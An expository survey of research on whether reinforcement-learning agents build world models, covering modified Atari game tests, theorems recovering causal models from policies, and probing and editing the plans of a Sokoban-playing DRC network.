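The agents lost points on all nine modified games, while people gained on eight, although several of the human gains are smaller than the spread between players. The kind of change is a poor predictor of how much the agents lose. Law changes erased between a fifth and all of the agents' lead, and the effects of the two layout changes also differed greatly. It seems to matter more whether the agent's way of playing depended on what changed. In Ms. Pac-Man, Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents were following a remembered pattern through the maze. The agents' score of 456 in a new maze, where random play gets 135, fits that conclusion well.

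An agent whose score falls steeply when a game is modified can still do about as well as human players, or better. In lazy Pong, the "collapsed" agents scored −12.6 and the human players −12.2. In one-armed Boxing, the agents narrowly beat their opponent, while the human players lost by almost 13 points.

### Easier for people, but not for a learner

The two zeros are less damning than they look, because PPO agents trained on these same versions also scored 0, the same as random play. A person, by contrast, can easily reach the top of the screen when there are no barrels to dodge.

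The reason is clearest in Kangaroo. The player is supposed to climb through the level and rescue a baby kangaroo, but fighting the monkeys on the way earns 4.5 times as many points as the rescue, so an agent trained on the score learns to fight. Without the monkeys, it can no longer earn most of the points it knew how to get, and the rescue is too far away to discover by trial and error. When Delfosse and colleagues also started the player on a random floor, sometimes close to the baby, agents learned to reach it.

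Simplifying Freeway can help an agent learn it. An agent trained with the C51 algorithm, in a setting where rewards were sparser than usual, failed to learn the game in 10 million steps. When the cars were parked, it found its first rewards in under a million steps. After 7 million steps with parked cars and 3 million with moving traffic, it could cross the road. Parking the cars lets the agent reach a reward sooner, whereas removing the monkeys takes away the early rewards.

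So difficulty has been ruled out for human players, but not necessarily for the agent. A world model also might not have helped the agent in Kangaroo. A model of the transition dynamics predicts that a ladder leads to the next floor, but not that reaching the baby earns points, and a planner that had never encountered that reward would have no reason to climb.

Frostbite has the opposite problem. Its performance change of −0.19 suggests a fairly robust agent, but PPO agents trained on the version with motionless ice scored 991, nearly four times as much as agents transferred from the original game. The transferred agents kept most of their old score but took almost no advantage of what had become easier. Performance change doesn't capture this because it compares an agent's score on the changed game with its score on the original, while regret compares it with the best possible score on the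 changed game. The score of agents trained on the changed game is a better approximation of that best score, and it is available and well above random play for seven of the nine variations. By this standard, the evidence against the Pong, Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man agents is strong, while Kangaroo and Donkey Kong provide little evidence.

### The larger comparison with people

The human averages in the table come from very few players. The Darmstadt group extended the comparison to more algorithms and many more people in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. IMPALA, a model-free algorithm in which many copies of an agent collect experience for a single learner, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games. People improved on most of the simplified games. The researchers analysed 128 of the 160 participants who finished, though they also give the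 number as 134. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

The study also included agents that work with the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, and their performance dropped less. All the agents in the study were model-free, so planning with an explicit model can't explain the smaller drop. These agents probably benefited from a better description of the scene, much as A3C benefited from entity information in two of the Breakout variations.

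The comparison between people and agents isn't fair to the agents. Only the participants saw a screen describing what had changed, and only they could learn during the test, because the agents' weights were frozen. The PPO agents in the 2024 experiment also saw only the last four frames at any moment, so they couldn't remember that the opponent had stood still on the previous point.

The earlier figures suggest that practice may have raised the human scores. In Freeway, the human average rose by 7.6 points when the cars were painted black, although this doesn't make the traffic easier to cross. It rose by only 0.7 when the cars were put in line, which should help. With so few players, this may be noise, but practice would produce the same pattern. Practice may also account for some of the human gains in other games, though it is unlikely to explain a fivefold gain in Kangaroo or a sixfold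 one in Frostbite.

This problem is serious if the human scores are meant to show that people adapt and agents don't. A fairer test would score people on their first few moments in the new game, or let the agents train on it for as many frames as people play. The problem is smaller if the human scores are only meant to show that the game hasn't become harder. Practice could mask a slight increase in difficulty, but removing the barrels from Donkey Kong is very unlikely to make it harder.

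### Rebuilding the games from source code

HackAtari changes a game by editing its memory, so it can stop the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing but can't move the ladders, whose positions are fixed in the program. Most of its changes to a game's dynamics therefore disable something already in the game. To get past this limit, Delfosse and a larger team wrote new versions of 45 Atari games and released them as *JAXtari*. All the rules are in ordinary source code that researchers can edit.

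In the Pong code on jaxatari, the project's documentation site, one line makes "left" on the joystick move the paddle up, and the next makes "right" move it down. Swapping the two would reverse the controls. None of the ten ready-made changes for Pong does this, but one removes the paddle's acceleration. In other games, ready-made changes reverse the gravity of suns and planets, make a tennis ball bounce higher or let a spaceship turn instantly. These are law changes in the full sense, because the same objects remain but behave differently.

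JAXtari has two systems for making changes. If the original game computes the next state as $s' = f(s,a)$, an internal modification replaces the rule itself before the game starts, while a post-step modification lets the original rule run and then edits the result:

$$s' = f_{\text{new}}(s,a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad s' = g\big(f(s,a)\big).$$

A researcher can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, for example, by replacing the routine that controls them with one that does nothing, or by letting it run and deleting the monkeys after every step. Both methods change the transition function, and an agent that sees the same states can't tell which one the researcher used. Internal modifications suit changes to physics or speed, and post-step modifications suit changes such as moving an object or ending the game early.

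The team trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, for 10 million steps and in three separate runs, then tested them on the modified versions without further training. Performance fell on most modifications, including simplifications, and rarely improved. The researchers also averaged the size of the change regardless of its direction, so that gains in one game couldn't cancel losses in another, and this average stayed well above zero. On several games, changing only the objects' images was enough to make the agents fail. Because the rules of those games hadn't changed, this suggests a problem with recognition rather than the lack of a model.

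The team doesn't expect an agent trained in the original emulator to play JAXtari's rebuilt games without retraining, because tiny differences in implementation are enough to disrupt its play. This doesn't distort the scores, since training and testing both take place inside JAXtari. But if an agent can fail in a careful copy of its own game, failure in a modified game is only modest evidence that the agent lacks a world model.

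Breakout shows how much the test result can depend on the particular change. Three of the game's eight ready-made modifications recolour the ball, the bricks or the paddle, and two resize the paddle. The other three make the ball drift to the right, fall under gravity or always move at top speed. An agent that habitually stays beneath the ball should cope quite well with the drift. It might well outperform a planner that calculates the landing point by the old rules, because such a planner will aim too far to the left and have to keep correcting itself as the ball comes down.

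The JAXtari team concedes that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons with the original score ambiguous. For instance, one version of the submarine game Seaquest punishes shooting, but an agent that keeps firing has not necessarily misunderstood how torpedoes work. The researchers recommend separating changes to appearance, dynamics and reward from one another, and simplifications from harder versions, although their own overall averages combine them.

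However, to separate planners from agents acting on habit, the test has to make some of the old actions wrong. If the old policy remains the best one, as with black cars in Freeway, an agent with good habits passes as easily as a planner does, and the test can only separate good habits from bad ones. Once some of the old actions are wrong, the old score no longer indicates what a good player would get. Training new agents on the changed game would supply a new standard, as it did in 2024. JAXtari makes this fast, with runs of 100 million steps finishing in under an hour on a single graphics processor, but its testing protocol doesn't require it.

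### No planner took the test

The agents in all these studies were model-free, so the data can't show that an agent that plans with an explicit learned model would have done better.

Some existing world-model agents are suitable for this test. The review *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) describes MuZero, which learns a model of a game and searches through possible futures before each move. MuZero set records on almost all the Atari games it played. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) evaluates two newer world-model agents, UniZero and ScaleZero. ScaleZero was developed on eight Atari games, four of which (Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Seaquest) already have HackAtari variations. The JAXtari team lists planning and world models among the future uses of its software.

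MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, good moves and the value of a position, which doesn't require it to represent the ball and paddles as a person would. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle is a good clue to all three, so MuZero could search many moves ahead at every step and still lose to an opponent that stands still.

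## The case that adapting to new consequences requires a model

An agent can fail a changed-rule test for many reasons, so some researchers argue from success instead. They reason that if an agent keeps choosing well after its actions start to have different effects, it must know something about those effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds this idea into its definition of an agent, which is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

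A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a valve would, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. An earlier definition counts a system as an agent if citing an objective makes its behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what a system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent.

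### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It makes a decision, $D$, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's position, $X$, matches its decision with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility, $U$, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

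This can be drawn as the chain $D \to X \to U$. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable behaves. The mechanism of $X$ is the slipperiness $p$, that of $U$ is the cheese probability $q$, and that of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. To test for agency, an experimenter changes $p$ or $q$, makes sure the mouse is aware of the change, and checks whether the decision rule changes too. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the altered mechanism to the decision rule. The method identifies agents by these arrows, which run from the mechanisms of a decision's consequences back to the rule for making it.

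Going right gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter lowers $p$ to 0.25, the two figures trade places, and a well-informed mouse goes left. This is a law change, and much the same one as reversing the controls. Lowering $q$ to 0.1 also makes left the better choice, but it moves the cheese and leaves the ice alone.

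The mouse can adapt only if the change comes before it settles on a decision rule. It might learn about the new ice over many trials. If the experimenter alters a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse cannot take the change into account.

The adaptation that Kenton and colleagues describe usually happens in the process that produced the policy. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when taken together with its design process. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't, because its weights are frozen, though a network with memory that adapts within an episode could be an exception. By this definition, we should expect most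 trained policies to fail a test with frozen weights, however they work inside.

Adapting in this sense doesn't require a world model either. Suppose a model-free learner stores one value for "left" and one for "right". If it trains again on the new ice, the values will move to 0.7 and 0.3, and it will switch to going left. The learner and its training together meet the definition, but they never estimate $p$. The stored values aren't enough to work out $p$, since $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.25$ would have produced the same ones.

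### Recovering a causal model from an agent's policies

Richens and Everitt, two of the six researchers who wrote *Discovering Agents*, later argued that an agent needs a model to adapt to a wide enough range of changes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), they proved that if an agent has low regret across a large set of changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be computed from its policies.

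Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, the network also predicts what happens if someone intervenes to set a variable. They add one decision and one utility to the network.

The changes are "local interventions", which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone. Fixing a variable at 3, adding 2 to it and flipping a yes to a no are all examples. A mixture of interventions chooses among several at random, with set probabilities. If $\sigma$ is a change, $\pi_\sigma$ the agent's policy under it and $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best policy, the agent must satisfy

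$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

for every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. If $\delta = 0$, the policies determine the whole causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the utility directly or indirectly. For small $\delta$, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to $\delta$, and some weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse: a good causal model contains enough information to find a low-regret policy for any of these changes.

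The method of recovery is to look for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give a small example. An agent earns 1 for matching a variable $A$, which is either 0 or 1. When another variable, $B$, is 0, $A$ is 0 with probability 0.7, but the experimenter doesn't know this. The experimenter tells the agent that with probability $q$ (no longer the cheese), $B$ will be set to 0, and that otherwise $A$ will be set to 1. The chance that $A$ is 0 is then $0.7q$, so the best guess switches from 1 to 0 when

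$$0.7q = 0.5, \quad\text{that is, at } q = \tfrac{5}{7}.$$

If the agent switches at 5/7, an experimenter can divide 0.5 by 5/7 to get a probability of 0.7. Repeating the test with $B$ set to 1 gives a probability of 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, $B$ must be a cause of $A$.

### What the agent knows and what its actions affect

The theorem's assumptions limit which agents it applies to. One assumption is that the agent knows exactly what has changed. It receives $\sigma$ as an input and must respond without retraining. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result more general, because coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does.

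Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to see what has changed. To judge the patients' risks well after every possible move of this kind, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The agent must also adapt to every mixture of local interventions. Even two yes-or-no variables can each be remapped in four ways, which gives 16 combinations and infinitely many mixtures of those. The variables must each have finitely many values and must include all common causes, although the agent needn't observe every variable. The experimenter must know the utility function, and the best policy must depend on the environment. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned exceptions, such as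 one where a variable changes how widely the results spread but not their average.

For changed-rule tests, the most important assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any environment variable that affects its utility. A weather forecaster satisfies this assumption because a forecast doesn't change the weather. The mouse violates it because its decision affects its position, which determines whether it gets the cheese. Richens and Everitt list Markov decision processes among the tasks their theorems don't cover. So the theorem as proved doesn't apply to an agent in a grid with reversed controls, or to any of the agents that researchers have tested on modified Atari games.

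They expected that someone could remove this restriction, since it mainly simplifies their proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proving a version for agents whose actions affect their environment. Their earlier workshop paper shows that removing the restriction can require stronger assumptions. There, the agent must respond perfectly to every change, not just well, and for a single decision the experimenter must know the action's immediate effects in advance, which are exactly what a law change alters. Their method for sequences of decisions requires less. The experimenter needs to know only what an action affects within the same time step, and can recover the transition dynamics, meaning how the action affects the next state.

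Even so, such a theorem may not cover reversed controls. In the small grid, pressing "right" at (2,2) normally leads to (3,2), but under reversed controls it leads to (1,2). No local intervention on the agent's position can reverse the controls everywhere, because the correct replacement for (3,2) depends on where the agent came from. But if the researcher adds a variable for the agent's displacement, a local intervention can reverse the controls by flipping that variable's sign. Whether the theorem covers the test therefore depends on which variables the researcher uses to describe the environment.

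### Many goals in an unchanged world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem directly about transition dynamics. They keep the rules fixed and vary the goals instead. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent can see which state it is in. They also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input.

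The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. These combine into sequences, and sequences combine into either-or goals. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine through a series of steps or else find an engineer. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the agent must satisfy

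$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi'),$$

where $\delta$ is now a failure rate. If $\delta = 0.4$, the agent's chance of success is always at least 60% of the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

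The guarantee gets stronger as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. Even an agent that usually fails must have accurate knowledge if its goals are deep enough, though the relative error can still be large for rare transitions.

### Where the choice flips

If square (2,2) of the small grid has some of the mouse's ice on it, pressing "right" there moves the agent to (3,2) with probability 0.75, and otherwise the agent slides back to (1,2). The episode no longer ends at (5,2), so the agent can keep moving indefinitely. The experimenter wants to find the 0.75 probability.

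The agent starts at (1,2), and the experimenter offers it a choice of two bets on its next 20 attempts at the icy move. Pressing "right" first commits it to the bet that at most $k$ attempts will succeed, and pressing "up" first commits it to the bet that more than $k$ will. Since the agent can always get back to (2,2) for another attempt, its chance of winning depends only on the ice.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first press |
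|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.214 | 0.786 | up |
| 14 | 0.383 | 0.617 | up |
| 15 | 0.585 | 0.415 | right |
| 16 | 0.775 | 0.225 | right |

An optimal agent switches from "up" to "right" at $k = 15$, the median number of successes. Dividing this median by 20 gives exactly 0.75 only because 0.75 is a multiple of 1/20.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 may choose the worse bet only when that bet has at least 60% of the better one's chance of success. This is true at 14 and 15 but not at 13 or 16, so the agent switches at 14, 15 or 16, and the estimate lies between 0.70 and 0.80. The general guarantee is looser. A goal with twenty attempts has depth 41, for which the formula allows an error of up to 0.125. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 at the same failure rate, the agent would have to handle goals with more than 6,000 subgoals.

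Without the ice, $P$ is always 0 or 1, so the error bound is zero for any failure rate below 1. A single attempt is enough to determine $P$, because an agent that bets against a certain outcome always loses. For an ordinary grid, the theorem therefore means that an agent that can pursue all these goals must know where each button leads.

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With up to 50 repetitions allowed in a goal, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the estimates were still good.

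This shows that the procedure can work on uneven agents. These agents were model-based, so the result isn't evidence that model-free agents acquire world models. Each agent had learned an explicit model, as its designers intended, and used it to choose its bets. The procedure recovered that model.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues proved the opposite for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If every goal must be met right after the first action, even an optimal agent's choices do not narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

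Such an agent needs to know only which action gives the best chance of reaching the target. In the icy grid, "right" is the best way to get from (2,2) to (3,2) whether it works 75% or 30% of the time, as long as no other action works better. In the world used in the proof, all actions have identical effects, so every choice is optimal and any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of $P$. Deeper goals are informative because they make the agent choose between different numbers of successes, which requires knowing more than which action is best.

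Another reason the theorem doesn't apply to most agents in changed-rule tests is that they have only one goal. The 14-entry list for the original grid reaches (5,2) as well as any policy could, but it can't respond to any other goal, so the experimenter can't test it with different ones.

The theorem also concerns the environment in which the agent is already competent. Suppose an agent meets all of these goals and someone then reverses its controls. The recovered model describes the old rules, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will revise it. Comparing their result with the 2024 one, Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, two features of a state might always change together because one causes the other. An agent with new goals needs to know only how likely each combination is after each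 action. If someone interferes with one of the features, the agent also needs to know which is the cause.

### A recoverable model and a model in use

An agent doesn't necessarily use a world model just because an experimenter can compute one from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this easy to see, though its main purpose is to strengthen the theorem. It extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two bets every time and reveal nothing. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in.

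Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals, and simpler ones. In the icy grid, an optimal agent would bet on four successes in a row (probability 0.316) over one failure (0.25), and on one failure over five successes in a row (0.237). These two choices are enough to place the probability of success between 0.724 and 0.755.

The proof for agents that can't see their state uses a policy whose first action is informed and whose later actions are random. Random movement is enough because there is no time limit, so the agent will eventually return to (2,2) and press "right" as many times as the bet requires. Cifuentes remarks that the agent reasons only at the first step, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

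An agent could have a list of 21 entries, one for each bet on 20 attempts. The list has "up" for every $k$ from 0 to 14 and "right" for every $k$ from 15 to 20. After its first press, the agent moves at random. It is optimal for all 21 goals, and an experimenter can recover the 0.75 from its choices. But when it chooses, it only looks up an entry, so it is acting on habit.

Does this agent have a world model? The list contains the information, since an experimenter who knows the binomial distribution can derive a prediction from it, but the agent has no procedure for doing so. It therefore couldn't use the list to get the 0.75 for another purpose, such as deciding whether to avoid the ice on the way to (5,2).

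Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that their theorem proves a world model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. They also conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is right if it means that training must somehow supply the information, because nobody could fill in the list correctly without evidence about the ice. But it doesn't follow that the agent must predict and compare outcomes when it acts.

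*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same criticism of the 2024 theorem. It calls the result a real advance but says the term "world model" is misleading, because the theorem concerns only a mind's behaviour, and whether a mind consults a model is a question about its structure. The post compares the result to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in economics. If someone's bets are consistent in certain ways, an economist can compute a utility function that fits them, but this doesn't mean the person stores and maximises that function.

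Richens and colleagues see an important difference between their result and theorems of this type. An economist can fit beliefs and desires even to someone who chooses at random, and these need not reflect the real world, whereas the procedure of Richens and colleagues recovers the environment's true transition probabilities. This is a good answer to the objection that the model is just an interpretation of the agent's behaviour. But it doesn't answer the criticism about structure, since the 0.75 in the list is also true.

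A better reply is that no network could store a separate answer for every goal. The 21 entries cover one transition, and the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent that handled them all would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and a model of the transitions is an obvious candidate. This seems right, and it makes it quite likely that a very general agent uses a model. But this argument about storage goes beyond the theorem, whose proof uses only a small family of goals. A proof that needs fewer goals makes the theorem stronger but implies less about mechanism, because a shorter list is enough to satisfy it. To find out whether a particular agent consults a model, researchers would have to look inside the network, as Bush and colleagues did.

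### How little one passed test implies

Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the grid's controls are reversed, and a trained agent reaches the goal with no regret whether the lamp is on or off. If it trained under both conditions, it could have adapted perfectly to this announced law change by using two lists of 14 entries, one for each state of the lamp. The theorems don't rule this out, because they require a much larger set of changes than these two conditions.

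A single switch also reveals very little about what an agent knows. For the mouse on ice, the advantage of going right over going left is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. If $q$ is 0.9 and the mouse starts going left after a change to the ice, we learn that its policy suits some $p$ below one half, but not whether $p$ is 0.49 or 0. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of changes would still reveal part of the causal model. That seems reasonable, but with only one or two changes, we may learn only which action to take.

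If the agent keeps learning after the change, the inference is even weaker, because the 2024 theorem assumes that the agent responds using only what it already knows and the description of the change. The model-free learner on the new ice also adapted, but its first policy contained no information about how to act if the ice changed.

In most tests, nobody tells the agent what has changed. One objection, from the Alignment Forum post, is that the 2024 theorem assumes the agent perceives each intervention directly, as if through a sense organ outside the world. Real agents have to detect changes with the senses they have, and may fail to do so even if they know exactly how to respond. This doesn't undermine the theorem, which applies only to agents that succeed, but it means few real agents will meet its condition.

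A more demanding test would use more changes than an agent could have memorised. In the small grid, the four directions can be assigned to the four buttons in 24 ways, and separate lists for all of them would need only 336 entries in total. But if each of the 13 squares other than the start and the goal can also be free or blocked, there are 8,192 maps and 196,608 combinations of map and button assignment. An agent that did well on combinations it had never trained on couldn't be using a separate list for each. It would have to combine what it had learned about the buttons with what it had learned about the map, but it might not be planning, since stored predictions can sometimes produce the same choices.

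## The case for looking inside the network: agents that play Sokoban

An agent can make the same move from a stored response or from a plan, so its moves don't always show whether it planned. A third group of researchers therefore looks for planning in the computation that produces the moves. They try to find a representation of what the agent is going to do, watch it improve during the computation, and show that changing only that representation changes the agent's behaviour. A world model that an experimenter calculates from an agent's choices doesn't meet this standard, because the agent may not use anything like it. Most of the evidence so far comes from one puzzle game, Sokoban, and one kind of network.

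### A network that does better after waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible to solve. The standard levels have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area, and agents are tested on levels they have never played.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game with a model-free algorithm, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. Their network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. To update a square, it combines the numbers for that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. In the version that later researchers studied, the memory has three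 layers, and the network updates all of them three times before each move. If $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board and $s_{t-1}$ is the memory left over from the previous move, the new memory is

$$s_t = f\big(f\big(f(s_{t-1}, i_t),\, i_t\big),\, i_t\big).$$

Each application of $f$ is called a tick.

Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach. They expected a planner to cope with new arrangements, learn from little data and do better with more time to think, and the DRC did all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the test levels, against 84% for an earlier agent that simulates the future with an explicit model. With only 10,000 levels to train on, it did just 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by 3.5%, while the earlier agent's had fallen by 34%. It also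 solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they made it stand still for up to ten steps before its first move.

A list that pairs situations with actions can't explain these results, but a good set of rules of thumb might, if the network needs several ticks to apply them. Guez and colleagues recognized this problem and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. If planning means predicting and comparing consequences at the time of choice, the definition should exclude that network unless it has also learned the planner's method.

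In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported behavioural evidence from a DRC they had trained themselves. Their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step slightly reduces its reward. It does this mostly in the first five steps of a level, and making it idle for six steps at the start removes about three quarters of these early circles. The researchers also replaced circles with the same number of idle steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for the next 30 steps as it would have made after the circle. Walking in circles seems to give the agent time to compute. But extra time would also help a network that applies a heuristic over several steps, and the researchers say they can't rule out that explanation.

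### Reading future moves from the memory

Bush and colleagues first guessed how a DRC would represent a plan in Sokoban. For each square, the network might store the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, or "never" if it won't. It might also store the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. For example, if a box at (3,2) has to reach a target at (5,2), the stored push direction would be "right" at (3,2) and (4,2).

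They looked for these records with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from the numbers inside a network. Each probe takes the 32 numbers $g$ that one layer of the memory holds for one square, gives each label $k$ a score of $w_k \cdot g$, and picks the label with the highest score. With five labels, a probe has only 160 weights, which the researchers fitted on 3,000 games and tested on another 1,000. A probe this small can't solve a Sokoban level, so if it predicts the agent's moves well, the network must already have done most of the computation. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board, and it did far worse.

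A successful probe is still weak evidence of planning, because an agent following a memorised route could also store its next few moves. The way the records develop makes that explanation unlikely. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the records after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 games, the records became steadily better predictions of what the agent went on to do. In individual levels, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met. Sometimes the records first showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed one of them going to a different target.

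They also designed levels with a trap. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target for an immediate reward. But that target lies in the entrance to a corridor with another box and target at its far end, so taking the reward blocks the corridor for good. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three idle steps to do as well when it was 14 squares long. The probes suggest why. In the long corridors, the agent's route at first runs straight into the nearby box. Meanwhile, a second route grows back from the far end, and when it reaches the entrance, the first route changes so that the box goes elsewhere. It is hard to see why a habit of avoiding the trap would need more time for a longer corridor.

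Routes form even when the agent isn't on the board. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from several levels, so that no action could have any effect, and its memory still came to link boxes with targets. A mapping from situations to actions has no useful action to choose here, but a process that searches for routes between boxes and targets can run as usual. In some of these levels, though, the finished plan faded after many steps, and they have no explanation for this.

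They also changed the layout in the middle of a level. When they put a wall across a planned route, the network found another way round in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five. They suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones. If so, an agent can plan and still miss an improvement, so failing to exploit a change fully doesn't show that an agent isn't planning.

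### Changing the plan to change the route

A record of future moves might be a by-product that plays no part in choosing them. To find out, Bush and colleagues edited it. Because the probe recognises the label $k$ by the vector $w_k$, they added that vector to the memory at a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

The researchers built 200 levels from 25 designs and their rotations and reflections. In each level, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally takes the short path. The researchers added vectors to the network's activations to represent that the agent never steps on the short path and that it moves in a given direction onto the first square of the long one. In another 200 levels, they did the same with the route of a box. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with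 random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors did surprisingly well at steering the agent's path, and their success varied widely, so the clearest result comes from the third-layer edits for boxes. In the examples shown, the edits affected more than the next move, as the network built a new plan around the edited squares and then carried it out. This is good evidence that the agent uses the record to choose its moves.

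In a harder test in 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's memory at every step in ordinary levels to send a box in a direction it wouldn't otherwise have gone. This worked 44% of the time on average, or 78% if they counted a success when any of the three other directions worked. The edits tended to fail when they would have left a box stranded against a wall, as expected if the network checks a push before making it. Edits to the agent's own path worked only 7% of the time, far below the rates in the table. The difference makes sense if the boxes' routes come first and the agent's path matters only when it is walking between boxes, which is all it has to do in the levels with two paths.

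The 2024 study treats the evidence that a plan causes the agent's actions as conclusive, but it found very little evidence of search, in which an agent considers several plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The researchers couldn't find two plans in the memory at once, or anything that scored them. Planning as defined here requires comparing plans, so acting on a plan without that comparison doesn't qualify.

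### How the weights extend a path

A year later, much of the same team moved from using probes to studying the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and many have a plain meaning. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The team classed 59 of the 96 as path channels.

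To check the labels, they erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current picture alone. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the gap.

The network extends paths with its convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that combine each square with its neighbours. Consider one row of the board, and let $R(x)$ be the strength of "push right from column $x$". Leaving out the network's gates and non-linear steps, an update looks roughly like this:

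$$R_{\text{new}}(x) = R(x) + a\,R(x-1) + b\,R(x+1) - c\,B(x).$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive, and $B(x)$ is 1 where something should stop the path and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a box is in column 2 and a target is in column 6. The picture of the board activates $R(2)$, on the box's square, and $R(5)$, next to the target. In one update, the $a$ term extends the path forward from column 2 to column 3, and the $b$ term extends it back from column 5 to column 4. The two pieces now join, and the plan is to push right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The same terms also reach columns 1 and 6, where $B$ cancels them.

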